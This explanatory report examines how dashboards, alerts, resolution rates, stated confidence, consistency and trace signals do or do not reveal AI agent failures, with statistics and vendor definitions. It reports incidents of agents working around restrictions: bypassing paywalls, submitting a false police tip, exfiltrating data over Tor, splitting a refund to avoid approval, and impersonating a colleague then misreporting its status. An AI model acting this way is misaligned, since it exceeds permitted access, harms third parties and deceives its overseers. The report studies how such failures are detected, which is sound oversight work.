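Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that the company disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic reached anyone whose job was to review it.

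The danger here was misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by agents, but the problem for anyone watching a dashboard is the same. For eleven months, a chart of flagged conversations on these platforms would have shown zero, just as it would have if a working filter had nothing to catch. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February while the gap was still open, rated the risk as very low and did not consider these platforms. The company now says the risk at that time was low, one step higher than the report's rating.

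Anthropic still had the raw conversations, so it used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people sent in the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people tried to provoke bad answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the 378 chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This result is a good reason to keep raw records even when nobody looks at them. But it doesn't prove that the filters were unnecessary or that there are no other gaps. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

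### A false tip to the police

Models in the security exercises had been told to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious incidents on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In one type, Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In another, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have submitted.

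Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The shop's agent did the same when it split a $600 refund to avoid waiting for approval.

The best-documented case involved the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026) reports that the false tip came to light two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia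 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from* (2026), 81 days after the model sent the tip.

The police had not known about the tip. When they searched the site's records, they found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam filter prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also removed the best chance that the recipient would notice the tip and ask who had sent it.

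Anthropic began its July review five days after the incident, but that review covered security exercises, and this was a different kind of test. In September, the company said its wider search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. That statement could also be true despite a false tip to the police, because Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe. Dashboards can mislead in the same way. Agent 365's "agents at risk" card counts only agents with high-severity risks, so it can show zero even when many agents have less severe ones.

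Anthropic rated the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. It has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### A faster alarm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident within about three days. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, which AISI had deliberately given them access to.

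The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the problem. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Network monitoring and the transcripts were more useful together than either would have been alone. The monitoring, which does not depend on what an agent writes about itself, gave the first sign of a problem. The transcripts then showed what the agent had been doing and, when AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which other runs had gone wrong.

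Catching the agent took some luck, because it used a service that security teams watch for. Ordinary web traffic might not have set off the alarm. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Some of the protection also came from people outside the institute, including a software maintainer who refused to accept malicious code from the agent.

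In both organisations, most of the delay came before anyone noticed the problem, so a faster stop button would have saved little time. Anthropic took months to start looking, then found three incidents in one day. The Next Web describes another case, in which contractors used a stolen access key for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

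### What "no alerts" proves

When a dashboard shows no problems, there may be none, the reviewer may have missed them, or the alerts may be unable to detect them. To calculate how much a clean result rules out, a buyer needs some idea of how reliably the reviewer and alerts catch problems.

Suppose that the shop has handled 100,000 runs and that a reviewer picks 300 of them at random, reads them and finds no failures. If a share p of all runs has failed, the chance that 300 random runs are all good is

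```
(1 − p)³⁰⁰
```

The chance of drawing a clean sample falls to 5% when the failure rate is just under 1%. The clean sample therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 1%. There could still be up to about 1,000 failures among the 100,000 runs.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer recognises only half, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − p/2)³⁰⁰, and the limit doubles to about 2%, or 2,000 failures. If the reviewer recognises 39%, the rate at which programmers fixed silent defects in the coding experiment, the limit is about 2,500 failures.

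| Random runs read, no failure found | Failures still possible per 100,000 runs, if the reviewer recognises all | If the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| 1,000 | About 300 | About 600 |
| 3,000 | About 100 | About 200 |

These are upper limits, so the true number could be zero. A buyer with other evidence that the agent is reliable can reasonably expect it to be well below the limit. But reading 300 clean traces at five minutes each would take 25 hours, and many buyers would probably consider that a thorough check.

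The absence of automated alerts needs a slightly different calculation, because the software may examine every run. What matters then is the share of failures it can detect, here called s. If there have been F failures and the alerts detect each one independently with probability s, the chance of complete silence is

```
(1 − s)^F
```

If s, the chance that a failure triggers an alert, is 50%, silence makes five or more failures unlikely, since five failures would all go undetected only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If s is 1%, it would take about 300 failures to make silence unlikely. If s is zero, no number of failures would trigger an alert. For split refunds, s is close to zero for the shop's alerts on error rate, response time and escalations, so a quiet month is almost no evidence about how many occurred.

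An agent's failures may also not be independent. If it has found one workaround and uses it repeatedly, an alert that misses the first case will probably miss the rest, so five such failures provide closer to one chance of detection than five.

### Runs that never reach the screen

A random sample gives the buyer information only about the runs it was drawn from. If a tenth of the shop's 100,000 runs leave no log, reading 300 logged runs, or even 3,000, reveals nothing about the 10,000 unlogged runs.

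Both products described earlier have limits of this kind. Agentforce's table of sessions leaves out those that customers start by email. Agent 365 shows detailed activity for only some connected platforms. Recent Claude models also return no reasoning text unless the buyer's software asks for a summary. These limits are public, but a reviewer who looks only at the charts would have no reason to suspect them. If 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly sessions began by email, a report of "no flagged sessions" could cover at most 80% of the agent's sessions.

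The missing runs may also be more likely to fail than the recorded ones. Customers who write an email may have more complicated problems than those who use the chat window, and an employee who connects an unapproved tool may also skip other precautions. Logs that cover 80% of runs can therefore omit much more than 20% of the failures.

### From a laboratory to a buyer

None of these cases comes from a buyer's own deployment, and their failure rates don't apply to one. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went badly wrong, or about 1 in 23,500, compared with 10 of AISI's 122. AISI's rate was much higher partly because it had deliberately given its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's exercises were sealed. Both organizations also ran the models without the hacking filters that ordinary customers get.

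Anthropic believes behaviour as serious as that in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. That seems reasonable for break-ins, but it is less reassuring about working around restrictions in general, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was only doing example tasks on web pages when it wrote to the police.

An AI lab can investigate an agent's misbehavior much more easily than a buyer can. Anthropic could read the models' complete reasoning, restart a run from the middle with altered evidence, examine a model's internal activity and have Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. A buyer usually has a summary of the reasoning at best, and can't rerun last month's customer interaction on the model version that handled it. If Anthropic needed all of this to correct its first explanation, a buyer should be cautious about inferring an agent's motives from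 a trace.

The shop does have some advantages as a buyer. It has far fewer runs to search, knows its own rules, and holds payment and stock records that the agent didn't write. If an accountant happens to notice the three $200 refunds for the television, the shop can use a year of logs to add up the refunds per customer. In an afternoon, it can find everyone who received more than $200 without approval, including cases that no alert flagged.

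Searching logs after an incident works only if the logs still exist. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a buyer that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had none left from January.

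## Do usage, error and resolution figures predict failures?

Reviewers watch the dashboard figures and open the logs when one changes, so the figures are useful as warnings only if they change when something goes wrong. A buyer who knows which runs were good and which failed can test whether the figures do.

### How to test a predictor

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs fail. An alert flags 90 of the failures, but it also flags 5% of the good runs.

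| | Failed runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detection rate is the share of failures that the alert flags, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of flags that point to real failures, here about 1.8% (90 of 5,085 flags). A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% detection rate even though a reviewer who opened 100 flagged runs would typically find only one or two failures.

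Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If 1,000 of the 100,000 runs failed, the same alert would have a precision of about 15%. In a vendor's test where half of the runs failed, its precision would be 95%. A buyer who hears a precision figure should ask what share of the test runs failed.

An alert with low precision can still be useful. The 5,085 flagged runs contain 90 failures, compared with about five in a random selection of the same size. If a reviewer recognises half of the failures and each trace costs $3 to read, reviewing the flagged runs is worth the expense as long as each failure caught saves more than about $340.

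A figure's lead time, meaning how long before the harm it changes, also matters. If the payment service slows down at 9:00 and starts to time out at 9:20, an alert on response time gives the shop 20 minutes to act. The shop's annual accounts might show nearly every wrong refund, but months too late to prevent any of them.

A buyer can easily run this test in a way that makes the figure look better than it is. If the buyer counts a run as failed only when it raised an error, every failure will show up in the error rate by definition. A buyer who checks only flagged runs can learn the alert's precision but not its detection rate, because the missed failures are among the runs they didn't open. In the example, a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged runs would have a 90% chance of finding none of the 10 missed failures.

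### Activity counts and run-time

No published study appears to have tested whether an agent's sessions, active users or run-time predict its failures. The nearest evidence comes from software development, where researchers have compared people's activity levels with the results of their work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who started using an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

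| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so a manager who judged results by commits would overestimate the gain sixfold. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Their explanation is that people still have to review and release the code, which has not sped up as much as writing it.

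Unreleased code may be good, so the gap between commits and releases isn't a failure rate. The study could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and it did not cover software that companies build for their own use. It does show that an activity count can rise steeply while results barely increase.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at one software company, is more favourable to activity counts. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise.

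He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though one would expect a public target to lead some staff to split their work into smaller pieces. The increase began when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target. The count therefore seems to have reflected real work, at least at a company with no limit on spending for AI tools.

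A dashboard of merged pull requests would have shown the company meeting its goal, but not the drop in human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews filled much of the gap.

Spending was an even worse guide to output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on one coding agent rose about twentyfold per developer, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Agent run-time is also a poor guide to output, since an agent that takes twice as long over each refund doubles its hours without handling any more refunds for the shop.

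The run-time figure can also rise when agents are working no more than before. Microsoft starts counting run-time when an organisation activates its Agent 365 licences, and the card covers up to 30 days. If the agents work a steady 100 hours a day, the card will show 1,000 hours after 10 days and 3,000 after 30. An administrator could easily mistake that increase for rapid adoption.

### Response times and errors

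Technical health figures predict some failures, sometimes very well. The table shows how five problems at the shop would probably affect each figure.

| Problem | Response time | Uptime | Error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service stops responding | Rises, perhaps before the first timeout | Normal for the agent | Rises |
| The agent's password for the stock database expires | Normal | Normal | Rises |
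| A search for the returns policy finds nothing, and the agent guesses | Normal | Normal | No change |
| The agent refunds the coffee machine instead of the kettle | Normal | Normal | No change |
| The agent splits the $600 refund | Slightly longer | Normal | No change |

An error appears when software rejects a request or fails to answer it. The payment service checks that the order exists and that the refund does not exceed what the customer paid. Both bad refunds pass those checks, and changing the alert's threshold would not help, because nothing in the error data distinguishes these runs from good ones.

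The dashboard's "agents with exceptions" card counts agents that have had errors, so an agent with one error adds as much to the total as an agent with a thousand. If the shop's busiest agent had already had an error that month, an outage in that agent might not change the total.

Averages can also hide problems. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that the US Social Security Administration's average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes in June 2025. The agency's inspector general found that callers who stayed on hold instead of asking for a callback waited 64.5 minutes. The agency had been using "wait time" and "average speed of answer" as if they meant the same thing. An AI agent's average response time could similarly look fine while customers with complicated returns wait much longer.

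Sometimes the figures are wrong. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, the US tax agency, examined reports on the agency's chat service for people who owe tax. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed only three. The software had probably miscalculated the length of chats. The IRS later limited staff to one chat at a time, but the reports still showed employees handling up to 11 at once. By December 2025, neither the IRS nor its vendor had found the root cause.

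A value of 603 is so absurd that anyone who looked closely would question it, but a value of two from the same fault would probably have passed as normal.

### What counts as a resolved case

Customer-service dashboards also report resolution and deflection rates, which sound much closer to results. Vendors define these rates differently, and the most important difference is how they count a customer who gives up. The table covers four products, with definitions from Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, Salesforce, and *Reporting metrics & attributes* for Fin, the customer-service agent from the software company Intercom.

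| Product | When a case counts as resolved | A customer who gets a wrong answer and leaves without a word |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer gives positive feedback, or leaves without a negative reply or a request for a person | Resolved |
| Zendesk's advanced AI agents | No person steps in, and a language model judges from the conversation that the agent met the request | Resolved, if the model accepts the answer |
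| Microsoft Copilot Studio, with generative AI | The customer confirms success, or the session times out while the agent isn't waiting for input | Resolved, or abandoned if the agent had asked a question |
| Salesforce Agentforce | An automated detector judges that the session fully resolved the task | Depends on the detector |

Many people who get what they need close the chat without saying so, but so do people who give up, which makes silence hard to interpret. Vendors can't ignore it, because counting only confirmed successes would make a good agent look bad. Fin reports confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, so a buyer can at least see how much of the total is inferred from silence.

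The deflection rate is defined even more loosely. Fin counts a case as deflected even if the customer left before getting an answer or after reacting badly to one. Zendesk counts every conversation that does not end in escalation. Microsoft notes that organisations disagree about whether abandoned sessions belong in the calculation.

Suppose that 1,000 customers ask the shop's agent a question in a month. Of these, 400 confirm that it helped, 200 leave silently after an answer, 100 leave after complaining about the answer, 50 leave before getting an answer, and 250 reach a staff member. By Fin's definitions, the confirmed resolution rate is 40%, the resolution rate is 60% and the deflection rate is 75%. All three are correct, but a manager who sees only the deflection rate might believe that three-quarters of customers got the help they needed.

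Even one vendor's definitions can be hard to reconcile. Salesforce's training unit defines the deflection rate as the share of sessions that ended without escalation, but later describes deflected sessions as those that ended at the user's request. In its fictional example, 38% of sessions are deflected, 42% escalated and 27% abandoned, a total of 107%. The example may just be careless, but a manager who learned the figures from it could not tell which sessions each one covers.

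A resolution rate can also jump because the vendor changes which conversations it counts. In July 2026, Fin stopped counting those the agent never had a chance to answer, such as ones on topics the buyer had told it to pass to staff. In Fin's example, an agent that resolves 250 conversations scores 33% under the old definition (250 of 750) and 50% under the new one (250 of 500). The change is defensible, because it is unfair to mark an agent down for questions it was not allowed to answer. Fin explained the change openly and left billing as it was. But existing custom reports keep the old definition, so two charts in the same company can show 33% and 50% for the same month.

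Zendesk has a financial reason to define resolution generously because it charges for each automated resolution, and a manager who chose the agent will usually be happy to report a high rate. Zendesk counters this incentive by using a model to check conversations and not charging for those that fail. However, the check is based on the text of the conversation, so if the agent wrote "I have refunded your kettle" but never sent the payment, the conversation would still look like a success.

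Under nearly any of these definitions, the split television refund counts as a resolved case.

### Do resolution rates match checked outcomes?

No public study appears to compare an AI agent's resolution rate with independently checked outcomes, so nobody outside the vendors can say how often issues marked "resolved" actually were. The IRS audit comes closest, although the service it examined combined a scripted chatbot with live staff and used no generative AI.

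When a live chat ended, the employee chose a code for the outcome. The code "resolved or deflected" covered both taxpayers who got an answer and those referred to another part of the IRS. The agency left out people who gave up before reaching an employee. TIGTA included them and calculated that 46% of chats were resolved, compared with about 58% when the same data exclude them.

Neither percentage is reliable. The reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 outcome codes for 613,056 chats, because employees sometimes chose several codes and sometimes none. Managers knew that the totals did not match but had not investigated. Meanwhile, the IRS had made the live chat service permanent and had claimed in an internal document that its chatbots reduced phone calls, though it had no analysis to support this.

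The auditors learned more by trying the chatbot themselves. They typed in 53 terms a taxpayer might use, and 44 (83%) got an inadequate answer or none. Sometimes the chatbot replied with computer code. The test was small and covered only one feature, and it can't show how many real conversations failed. But it took no special access, and it revealed a fault that the service's regular reports had not led anyone to fix.

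The chatbot also asked users whether its information had helped and thanked them for feedback that would "help improve our service". IRS officials told TIGTA that they did not collect or review the answers. But when the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, asked for a measure of whether chatbots resolve people's problems, the IRS replied that it already collects survey data, according to the office's *MSP #3*. The two statements may concern different chatbots. A satisfaction survey would not have shown whether problems were resolved, because a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

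### Complaints and repeat contacts

Figures on complaints, reversals, overrides and escalations can reveal failures that error counts miss, because a person can object to a result that the software accepted. But these figures can come late, and no public study appears to have measured how much warning they give when an AI agent fails.

Complaints nearly always follow the harm, and they come mainly from people who lost something. If a customer returns the $130 coffee machine and is refunded $30, they will probably complain once they check their bank statement. A customer who is refunded $130 for a $30 kettle has no reason to complain. The shop's complaint count can therefore reveal some of the errors that hurt customers but very few of those that hurt the shop.

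Surveys can also miss failures. The Taxpayer Advocate Service points out that the surveys the IRS offers after phone calls miss some unsuccessful calls, such as those that get cut off.

Repeat contacts can give a faster signal. Fin reports how often a customer starts a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. A rise might mean that the agent's answers don't work, although some of those customers will have an unrelated question. The measure would miss anyone who discovers the problem a week later, and it may miss people who switch to another channel. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a thread on Intercom's community forum, a user researching how teams measure resolution quality could find nobody discussing such switching. Zendesk treats one person's visits on different channels as separate interactions, so a customer who gives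 up on the chat and sends an email may appear as one resolved case and one new one.

### Reversals and overrides

A reversal, such as a cancelled refund or an undone code change, is stronger evidence of failure than a complaint because someone has decided that the original action was wrong. But reversals come later than complaints, and they happen only when someone notices the mistake.

At the company that doubled its pull requests, reversals per developer rose by about 40% while pull requests rose by about 80%. Reversals as a share of pull requests therefore fell by roughly 22%. A manager who watches that share would see an improvement, even though the people who clean up after bad changes would have more work.

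He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and a second check supports this. After a pull request labelled as AI-written, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature. But they warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Fewer people were reading the code closely, so a steady reversal rate could mean the code was as good as before or people were finding fewer of its faults.

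If an agent has to wait for approval, a reviewer can override it, by rejecting or changing its proposed action, before any harm occurs. But the override rate depends as much on the reviewer as on the agent. At the same company, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of reviews with comments therefore fell, which could mean that the code was improving or that reviewers were running out of time. The company would have to recheck some of the approved changes to find out which.

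### Escalations that never happen

Escalations are the most promising of these signals, because an agent that hands over a case has usually not yet done the damage. It helps to know the reason for the handover. Microsoft separates escalations that a customer requests, those that a business rule requires, and those that follow repeated failures, such as three failed attempts at the same task. A rise in the last kind suggests that customers are getting stuck, and it can appear the same day, well before they complain.

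Microsoft describes an escalation required by a rule, such as when a customer wants to transfer more than $25,000, as an expected outcome that needs no investigation. That is reasonable for each individual case, but a missing escalation does need investigation because it may mean that the agent has bypassed the rule.

The total escalation rate is unlikely to reveal this. Suppose the shop's agent normally escalates 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly sessions, including 300 refunds above $200. One month it splits 60 of those refunds into smaller payments instead of asking for approval. The escalation rate falls from 20% to 19.4%, a change that could easily happen by chance.

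The shop could compare two counts instead. Its order system can list the returned items worth more than $200, and its approval queue shows how many refunds the agent submitted. If there were 300 such returns and only 240 requests, someone should look up the other 60. A few customers may have accepted an exchange or a smaller refund, so the difference does not prove misconduct. But the comparison would give a reviewer 60 specific orders to check within the month, including the television.

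## Do confidence, consistency and AI-assigned scores predict failures?

The shop can count missing approvals because it knows which returns need one. For most of an agent's work, the buyer has no similar record of what should have happened. The buyer can still ask the agent how sure it is, repeat a task several times, look for warning patterns in the trace, or have a judge model score the result. Any of these methods could in principle reveal a silent failure, which an error count can't.

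### Stated confidence

After an agent finishes a task, software can prompt it to estimate how likely its result is to be correct. Calibration is how closely these estimates match the agent's actual success rate. For a well-calibrated agent, about 80% of the results it rates at 80% are correct.

Suppose that staff at the shop check 1,000 of the agent's refunds against the orders.

| Agent's stated confidence | Refunds | Correct | Actual success rate | Gap |
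|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 720 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of refunds, is 5.5 points (0.80 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 0), which is fairly good. But 80 of the 145 failures are in the top row. A manager who opened every trace with a confidence below 95% would read 200 traces and miss more than half of the failures, even if they recognized every failure they read.

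The manager needs discrimination, meaning that the agent is less confident when it has failed. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The refunds in the table give about 0.65. If the agent had said "85.5%" every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated, because that is its overall success rate, but its AUROC would have been 0.5.

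*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds, from τ-bench. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. When a newer agent reports 90% confidence, that figure may therefore be closer to its average success rate but still not help a reviewer find the 10% of tasks it failed.

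The customer-service result is encouraging for the shop, but it comes from only 26 tasks. The benchmark originally had 50, but 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the key. With those tasks included, the agents looked less well calibrated, because an agent that was confident and right could be marked wrong. A buyer who tests calibration against a hurried reviewer's verdicts will have the same problem.

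A related question is what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from an independent AI testing firm, calculates a "hallucination rate":

```
wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)
```

When models fail to answer a question correctly, they differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of, for example, admitting that they don't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

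The formula leaves out correct answers, so a model that knows a lot can have a high rate and still make few errors in total. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54. That score and the 11% rate imply about 59 correct and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. A model with the same knowledge that guessed as often as GPT-6 Astra would give about 21 wrong answers.

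These rates are for factual questions, so they don't apply directly to agent tasks. But the shop's agent is in a similar position when its search for the returns policy finds nothing. If it guesses, the dashboard has no error to count.

Neither Agent 365's overview page nor the Agentforce tabs show the agent's own confidence, although a buyer could instruct an agent to record it. Confidence would probably not have exposed the split television refund, because an agent that had paid the customer the full $600 would have good reason to call its result correct.

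### Consistency

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.9⁵), if its attempts are independent. Attempts often aren't independent, because some tasks are harder than others, so two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how often they succeed several times in a row.

| | Agent A is right 90% of the time on every task | Agent B is always right on nine tasks in ten and always wrong on the tenth |
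|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks it gets right five times out of five | 59% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Outcome consistency, a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, is the average over all tasks of

```
(2p − 1)²
```

where p is the share of an agent's attempts at the task that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A buyer could handle agent B by giving the tenth kind of task to staff. Agent A's failures could turn up anywhere.

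Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents usually chose similar kinds of actions on each attempt but took them in a different order, so a reviewer who compares two traces will see many differences that don't matter. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also affected some models considerably, which matters because the shop's customers will phrase the same request in different ways.

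*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five could solve every family when given several attempts, so the drop came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

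Those percentages probably overstate how often the models fail at everyday work, because the researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The exam also uses single questions rather than long agent runs. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, which would matter to a shop whose agent judges photographs of damaged goods.

Repeating a task can also reveal failures, because if the results differ, at least one is wrong. Work on failed runs, such as *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), looks inside a single attempt instead, but repetition requires no knowledge of how the agent works. Its weakness shows in *EarthRecord* (2026), in which agents answered each of 226 questions about land change in satellite images three times.

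| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 20 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 83 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave 76 wrong answers in 678 attempts, and 60 of them (79%) were on the 20 questions it got wrong all three times. Comparing its answers to one of those questions would have revealed a problem only if the wrong answers differed. The share was 62% for GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model on this test. Repeating a question is therefore least informative for the strong models that buyers would most like to use.

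Consistency is also hard to test on live work. The shop can't refund a customer five times to see whether the agent does the same thing, so it would need a test copy of its order system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of reliability measures, lists a strict version of the test in which every attempt must leave the stored data correct and cause no side effects, so five identical messages to the customer would not be enough. Neither Agent 365's overview page nor the Agentforce tabs include a consistency figure of this kind. Their success and error rates can't replace one because each real case normally occurs only once.

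An agent that splits every large refund into $200 payments is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues note more generally that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share.

### Errors, retries and long runs

Software can also count tool errors, repeated actions and steps in a trace without relying on a model's judgment. Research on failed runs gives some reason to expect these counts to help predict failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the runs (72%), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only 7.

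In one of the study's examples, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A loop counter would have detected the waiting, but only a check on changes to user accounts would have detected the renaming, which the agent should not have done.

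*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports a similar pattern in 47 failed coding runs. The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run. After the agent's first edit, 40 of the runs showed an explicit sign of failure and the other seven showed none.

Both studies looked only at failures, and an AI model annotated the runs in the first study. Agents also hit errors and recover in successful runs, so neither study can show how many false alarms an error count would cause. Failures also vary. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools; 48.6% of failed runs kept calling tools without recovering, while 26.7% stopped early or returned an invalid answer. An alert for repeated calls would help detect the first group but miss the second.

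Run length is an equally ambiguous sign of failure. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test in which agents used a scientific simulator, more than 60% of the strongest agents' failures reached the 24-step limit. Agents built on mid-range GPT models typically failed after seven to nine steps because they settled on an answer too soon. Some agents work longer on harder tasks, whether or not they succeed. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding runs in which the usual link between long runs and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

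### Hard tasks and bad runs

Task difficulty explains most of the success of software that predicts failure from traces. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. A predictor that rates every attempt at the harder task high risk and every attempt at the easier one low risk, without looking at any of the attempts, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task, it does no better than chance because it gives them all the same score.

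The researchers then compared real predictors in both ways. The table covers about 80,000 coding runs by three older Llama models.

| What the predictor uses | AUROC over all runs | AUROC among attempts at the same task by the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Only how often the model fails the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The first 5 turns of the trace | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| The first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| The first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |

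The trace contains some information about the individual run, and more as the run goes on, but it contains less for stronger models. In another collection of runs, by 17 models in ten domains, the predictor reached 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Even complete traces gave modest results, between about 0.58 and 0.66 in three of the comparisons. A reviewer who sorts finished runs of the same kind by their number of errors and retries would therefore do only a little better than sorting them at random.

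In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Predictors that read the trace had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many other models failed the same task reached 0.92. Adding the trace-based score made no measurable difference to predictions that already accounted for the task's difficulty and which model had run.

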